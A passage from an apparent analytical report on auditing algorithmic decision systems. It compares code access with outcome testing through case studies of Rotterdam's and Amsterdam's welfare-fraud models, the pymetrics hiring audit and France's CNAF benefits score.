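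In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors who can only submit queries will miss problems and struggle to explain the ones they find. Auditors with access to a model's internals can search for failures more efficiently, much as the gradient-based tools search near a loan model's decision boundary. The researchers also want auditors to see "outside-the-box" information, such as documentation, training data, code and the developer's own test results.

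The two papers mostly address different questions. Kroll and colleagues discuss what the public needs to trust a decision process, and they criticise disclosure as a general remedy. Casper and colleagues discuss what an expert needs to examine a system thoroughly, and they suggest secure facilities and legal agreements to keep the material confidential. A bank could address much of both arguments by showing its code and data to an auditor in a secure facility and publishing a commitment to the program, without making the code public.

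Casper and colleagues disagree with Kroll and colleagues about whether proof can replace access. A cryptographic proof covers only a property stated in advance, for example that the program ignores recorded sex. Nobody would have asked for a proof that the join keeps both groups in proportion until someone had noticed the loss. Casper and colleagues have the stronger case when the aim is to find unknown causes of bias, and Kroll and colleagues do when the aim is to show that a known rule applied equally to everyone.

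A Spanish case shows that public disclosure can still have a role. BOSCO is government software that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. After finding that it rejected some eligible people, Civio, a transparency foundation, asked for the source code. The government refused, and lower courts accepted its arguments about intellectual property and security. In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ruled for Civio and ordered access to the code.

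BOSCO applies eligibility rules written in law, so a reader can compare each condition in the code with the regulation. A reader would learn far less from a trained model's code alone. The ruling is also based on the public's right to information held by the state, which does not entitle a bank's customers to see the bank's code.

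## Systems examined through both their code and their outcomes

Outsiders can seldom compare a system's code with its decisions. They have done so, at least in part, for two Dutch welfare-fraud models, an American hiring tool and the score French benefit offices use to choose whom to check. The organisations' documents and later events show what the organisations believed about these systems and which evidence changed anyone's mind.

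### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help decide which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate. The model gave each person a risk score between 0 and 1, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. Some had to produce bank statements, and investigators went through the homes of others. Small errors could cost people part or all of their benefits.

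Reporters from WIRED and Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the model in 2023. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, explains that the city first gave the reporters the training code, the list of variables and its own evaluations, and eventually the trained model. It refused to release the training data and instead sent charts of each variable, but the web page with the charts also contained the underlying records, without names. The model was trained on 12,707 past investigations, according to PS News (2023).

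The 315 inputs included age, gender, marital status, neighbourhood, caseworkers' comments on people's appearance and about 20 variables on language. The list showed that the model used protected attributes directly, but how much they mattered was hard to tell from it because the model combined 500 decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it.

The team therefore ran the model. They first compared the scores of different groups in the original data. Then they copied the dataset, made everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other, and compared the scores again, which amounts to a paired test on real records. Reading the source code helped make this test valid. From the code and the data, the team identified more than 130 rules linking variables, for example, that anyone marked as a parent must have at least one child. Some altered records were still implausible, such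 as those of people over 60 with young children.

Anyone whose score would fall in the top 10% of the training data counted as flagged:

| Characteristic | Groups as recorded | After changing only this characteristic |
|---|---|---|
| Parenthood | Parents flagged at almost 1.7 times the average rate | 1.09 times the average rate, with one child |
| Gender | Women's average score 0.01 higher than men's | Women's score almost 0.02 higher, and women flagged 1.25 times as often |
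| Dutch language requirement | Those who had not passed flagged almost twice as often | More than 1.5 times as often as those who passed 720 days earlier |
| All measures of Dutch proficiency together | | Poor speakers flagged about 2.2 times as often as good ones |
| Age | Younger people scored higher | Average score ranged from 0.45 to 0.559 |

Much of the parents' disadvantage came from other characteristics associated with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. For women, other characteristics hid part of the effect, so someone with only the recorded scores would have seen about half of the penalty for being a woman. As a check, the team also generated artificial records. The model flagged men in these records slightly more often overall, but changing only a record's gender from male to female still raised its score.

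The effects of these traits also accumulated, so the model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother with several high-scoring traits as it was to flag a person with the opposite traits.

Simple counts of the records show that the training data was unrepresentative. People under 27 made up 6.93% of the city's welfare recipients, so a representative dataset would have contained about 880. It contained 52, although age was the model's most important input. About half of the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with around 21% of those the city checked at random. The city had selected many of the others because of anonymous tips or in campaigns aimed at particular groups, so the model may have learned whom officials used to suspect.

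Braun and colleagues did not have the outcome of each investigation, so they could show that the model gave higher scores to young people and people who spoke Dutch poorly, but not whether it was wrong about them more often. The city's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If that refers to the share of investigations that find something, about 32 in 100 would do so, compared with 21 under random selection, and the other 68 would find nothing.

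Rotterdam's code also contained a script for checking whether the model flagged too many people of one gender, age, district or relationship status. The handbook for the city's data scientists didn't mention the script, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it. The Dutch government had passed on Rotterdam's assurance, in written answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the city looked critically at whether its variables were discriminatory.

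Rotterdam had already paused the model when the journalists reported their findings. According to WIRED's account, republished by the Pulitzer Center, the city paused it in 2021, after government-backed auditors warned that some of the data could produce biased results and that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. Rotterdam told the reporters that it had also found bias in its own tests and could not remove it, despite changing the variables four times. After the criticism, the city decided that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background.

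### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its own model, Smart Check, in 2019 and tried to avoid such mistakes. The model would replace the caseworker who decides which new welfare applications to send to investigators. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases.

The model used 15 inputs, including previous benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint from MIT Technology Review, reports that the designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose a type of model whose predictions people can follow and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. An inspector checking only for direct discrimination, as in the Moodle audit, would have passed the model.

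The city gave reporters its code and documentation without a fight. It could not legally share applicants' records, so it ran the reporters' tests itself and returned the totals. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
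| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the last measure, because its flags were wrong more often for them, but it treated all other applicants worse by the first three. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others needed investigating, and no realistic model could equalise every measure with such different base rates. The city chose the second measure, which it calls the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

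Before the pilot, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

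To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted past cases in the training data. Among applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western nationalities. They did the opposite for applications that had not deserved investigation. After retraining, the two groups had almost the same false positive share. But the correction addressed only nationality. Parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew. The city had not looked at parenthood in its bias analysis.

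During the pilot in spring and summer 2023, the model processed nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly better at selecting them. It had also become more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than others, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men.

The inspector could have predicted the excess of flags from the training data. More than half of those records were labeled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. The model flagged anyone with a score above 0.56 (odds of 1.27). If the training data and the beneficiary population differed only in that share, the real odds that a beneficiary with this score was investigation worthy would be about 1.27 × 0.07/0.93 = 0.096, or a probability of 9%. Lighthouse Reports likewise concluded that the threshold was probably too low.

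The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may account for part of it. If 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the gap would be about 1.4 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. The true rates may have been higher, which would make the result stronger evidence of bias. However, a pilot of this size also could not have shown that the model was fair.

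The city's project manager said he could not definitely rule out discrimination, and his team wanted about another 12 months of testing. Instead, the official in charge of social affairs ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with such bias. Caseworkers went back to handling the applications, although they had also shown biases, which nobody had corrected.

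The city had not predicted this in its data-protection and human-rights assessments, and the consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data-protection officer had approved the project. The Participation Council, a committee that represents benefit recipients, had persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age. In March 2022 it nevertheless called for an end to the experiment because it considered the algorithm out of proportion to the small share of fraudulent applications.

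In its Algorithm Register entry for *Researchworthiness*, last changed in September 2025, the city marks the model as out of use but still describes it as treating groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. That was a fair summary of the tests before the pilot, but the entry leaves out how the pilot ended.

When the city reran parts of its analysis for the reporters, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and the results for the reweighted model differed slightly from those in its published bias report. The conclusions stayed the same, but a saved copy of the split would have let the city check the published results directly.

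### The pymetrics audit

Pymetrics sold employers a screening tool in which job applicants play short computer games. For each employer, the company trained a model to recognise applicants who play like that employer's successful staff. Before a model went into use, the company tested it on past players whose sex and ethnicity it knew, and required the model to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

In *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues describe an audit of this process by computer scientists at Northeastern University. Pymetrics let them inspect its source code, which outsiders rarely see in the hiring industry. They asked five questions:

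1. Does the code carry out the four-fifths test correctly?
2. Does the tool use demographic data to train its models or score applicants?
3. Could someone get a biased model past the test?
4. Do safeguards protect the process against mistakes or misconduct by staff?
5. Are the assumptions built into the code sound?

The auditors concluded that the tool carried out the fairness test as the company claimed and did not use demographic data to score applicants. They needed access to the code because, from the finished scores alone, they could not have known whether the company tested every model or only the ones it chose to show.

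The sociologist Mona Sloane criticised such audits in *The Algorithmic Auditing Trap* (2021) for checking whether a tool does what its maker promises, without asking whether the promise is the right one. The pymetrics audit did not cover whether the games predict success in a job. Satisfying the four-fifths rule does not show that they do, since a program that tossed a coin for each applicant would also satisfy it. The audit also did not follow real applicants through to hiring. The company's reference group of past players may differ from the people who apply to a particular employer, so a model could pass the test and still produce a low impact ratio in use.

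Pymetrics also paid for the audit, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper. The university team had negotiated the freedom to publish its findings, which reduces the conflict of interest but does not broaden the audit's scope. The second and third questions were tests that the tool could have failed. Within that scope, the audit is good evidence about the code, but it gives little evidence about who got jobs.

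### The French family-benefits score

The French system shows that outsiders can learn a lot from a model simple enough to read. CNAF, the national family-benefits fund, scores recipients to help local offices choose whose files to check. In November 2023 the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net published code for older versions of the algorithm, along with an analysis.

In *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, a question to the government, the member of parliament Catherine Couturier wrote that the program gives each variable a coefficient between −0.81 and +0.89, adds up the coefficients and converts the total into a risk score between 0 and 1. In a logistic regression, the usual model of this kind, a coefficient of 0.89 multiplies a person's odds by e^0.89 ≈ 2.4. It would raise a 10% risk to 21%, while a coefficient of −0.81 would lower it to about 5%.

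A reader could therefore see which circumstances counted against people, and by how much, without running the code. Low income, unemployment and receiving minimum-income benefits all raised the score. The reporters needed a simulation to learn the same about Rotterdam's model because it had 500 trees.

The coefficients could not show how many people in each group received high scores, because that depends on how circumstances combine in the population. They also could not show how often a check found nothing, or whether the differences in treatment were justified. The score was not the only reason for a check, since local offices also pick files because of inconsistencies or reports from other bodies (CNAF, 2026).

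CNAF's model looks for overpayments but not underpayments, a choice CNAF defends on practical grounds. According to the minutes of its ethics committee, published by CNAF (2025), recipients or local offices eventually correct 90% of underpayments without such a check, but only 40% of overpayments. This is a reason to look for overpayments, but it doesn't show whether the resulting checks fall unfairly on some groups. An outsider would need the results of the checks to judge that, and CNAF told Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited its model for bias.

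The code led to a lawsuit. According to a later brief by La Quadrature du Net, it and 14 other organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, on 15 October 2024 to overturn CNAF's refusal to abandon the scoring. Ten more had joined by January 2026, when CNAF introduced a new version of the model and published its source code, which it had previously refused to do. CNAF (2026) presents the new version as part of its effort to reduce incorrect payments, so it is unclear how far the lawsuit prompted the change.

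La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) adds that an internal CNAF study from 2025, which the coalition has submitted to the court, found discriminatory effects. But the ethics committee's minutes cite a comparison of two models as evidence that there is no direct discrimination. Both can be correct, because the effects could come from proxies. The plaintiffs also allege direct discrimination.

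They have also had to argue about a program whose code they could not read. The decision they are challenging concerned the version CNAF introduced in 2018, which is newer than the code published in 2023 and older than the code published in 2026. In a February 2026 brief, La Quadrature du Net (2026) said it had requested the 2018 version in January and had received no answer.

A hearing was due in spring 2026, according to Solidaires, a trade-union federation. The plaintiffs want the court to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose ruling would apply across Europe. In April the Défenseur des droits, the French rights ombudsman, published its own criticism in *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales* (2026), objecting that targeting leads to excessive checks on some groups, that the justification for treating them differently is only approximate, and that officials have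 not properly evaluated the effects.

According to minutes published by CNAF (2025), an ethics working group advising the agency noted in November 2025 that the risk of litigation over such models was high across Europe. Its members expected that CNAF would struggle to avoid a debate about choosing files to check at random. Random checks would also provide the data needed for an outcome audit, because they show how common errors are in each group regardless of whom the model flags.

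### Which evidence changed a decision

| System | Code or model | Outcomes | Documents | What changed a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Direct use of age and gender, and about 20 language variables | Large gaps in simulated flagging, with error rates by group unknown | A bias script that nobody used, and assurances to parliament | External auditors' criticism and the city's own tests, in 2021 |
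| Amsterdam | 15 inputs, none of them a protected attribute | Bias against non-Dutch people and men before correction, and against Dutch people and women in the pilot | Completed impact assessments and a favourable register entry | Test results led to the correction, and pilot results to the end of the project |
| Pymetrics | A working four-fifths test and no demographic data in scoring | Tests on past players, but no hiring results | A scope agreed with the company | No reported change |
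| French family benefits | Coefficients that raised the scores of people in precarious circumstances | An internal study that, according to the plaintiffs, recognised discriminatory effects | Ethics committee minutes that support the absence of direct discrimination | A new model and published code in January 2026, for reasons that remain unclear |

In France, the code evidence came first, and campaigners could object to specific published coefficients two years before the internal study. In Rotterdam, the public got its first measurements of bias from the variable list and the model, but the city had already acted by then. In both cases, the code contained inputs that many people would object to on sight.

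Amsterdam's code contained no such inputs, and the bias was visible only in the outcomes. The same was true of the health-cost algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. When designers have already removed the obvious problems, the code is likely to be more useful for explaining a disparity already found in the outcomes than for identifying who is disadvantaged.

Investigators gained access in different ways. The reporters in the Netherlands used public-records requests, and Rotterdam's training data was disclosed by accident. Pymetrics invited its auditors. None of these inspections relied on the new right of EU authorities to see source code. The Markup's *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (2023) points out that six years passed between the introduction of Rotterdam's model and the first full public account of it.

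These four cases cannot establish how often code inspection succeeds. If they were a random sample and inspection revealed something important in two of them, the 95% interval for the success rate would run from about 7% to 93%. But the sample is not random. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries, and Rotterdam became the centrepiece of its series because of the access it gave, not because its system was especially novel. Amsterdam could be open because it had taken such care, pymetrics had a commercial interest in a good result, and the French campaigners published code they already opposed. Faults that an organisation finds and repairs before release rarely become public, and when an inspection finds no fault, that result alone does not establish whether there was none or the inspection missed it.
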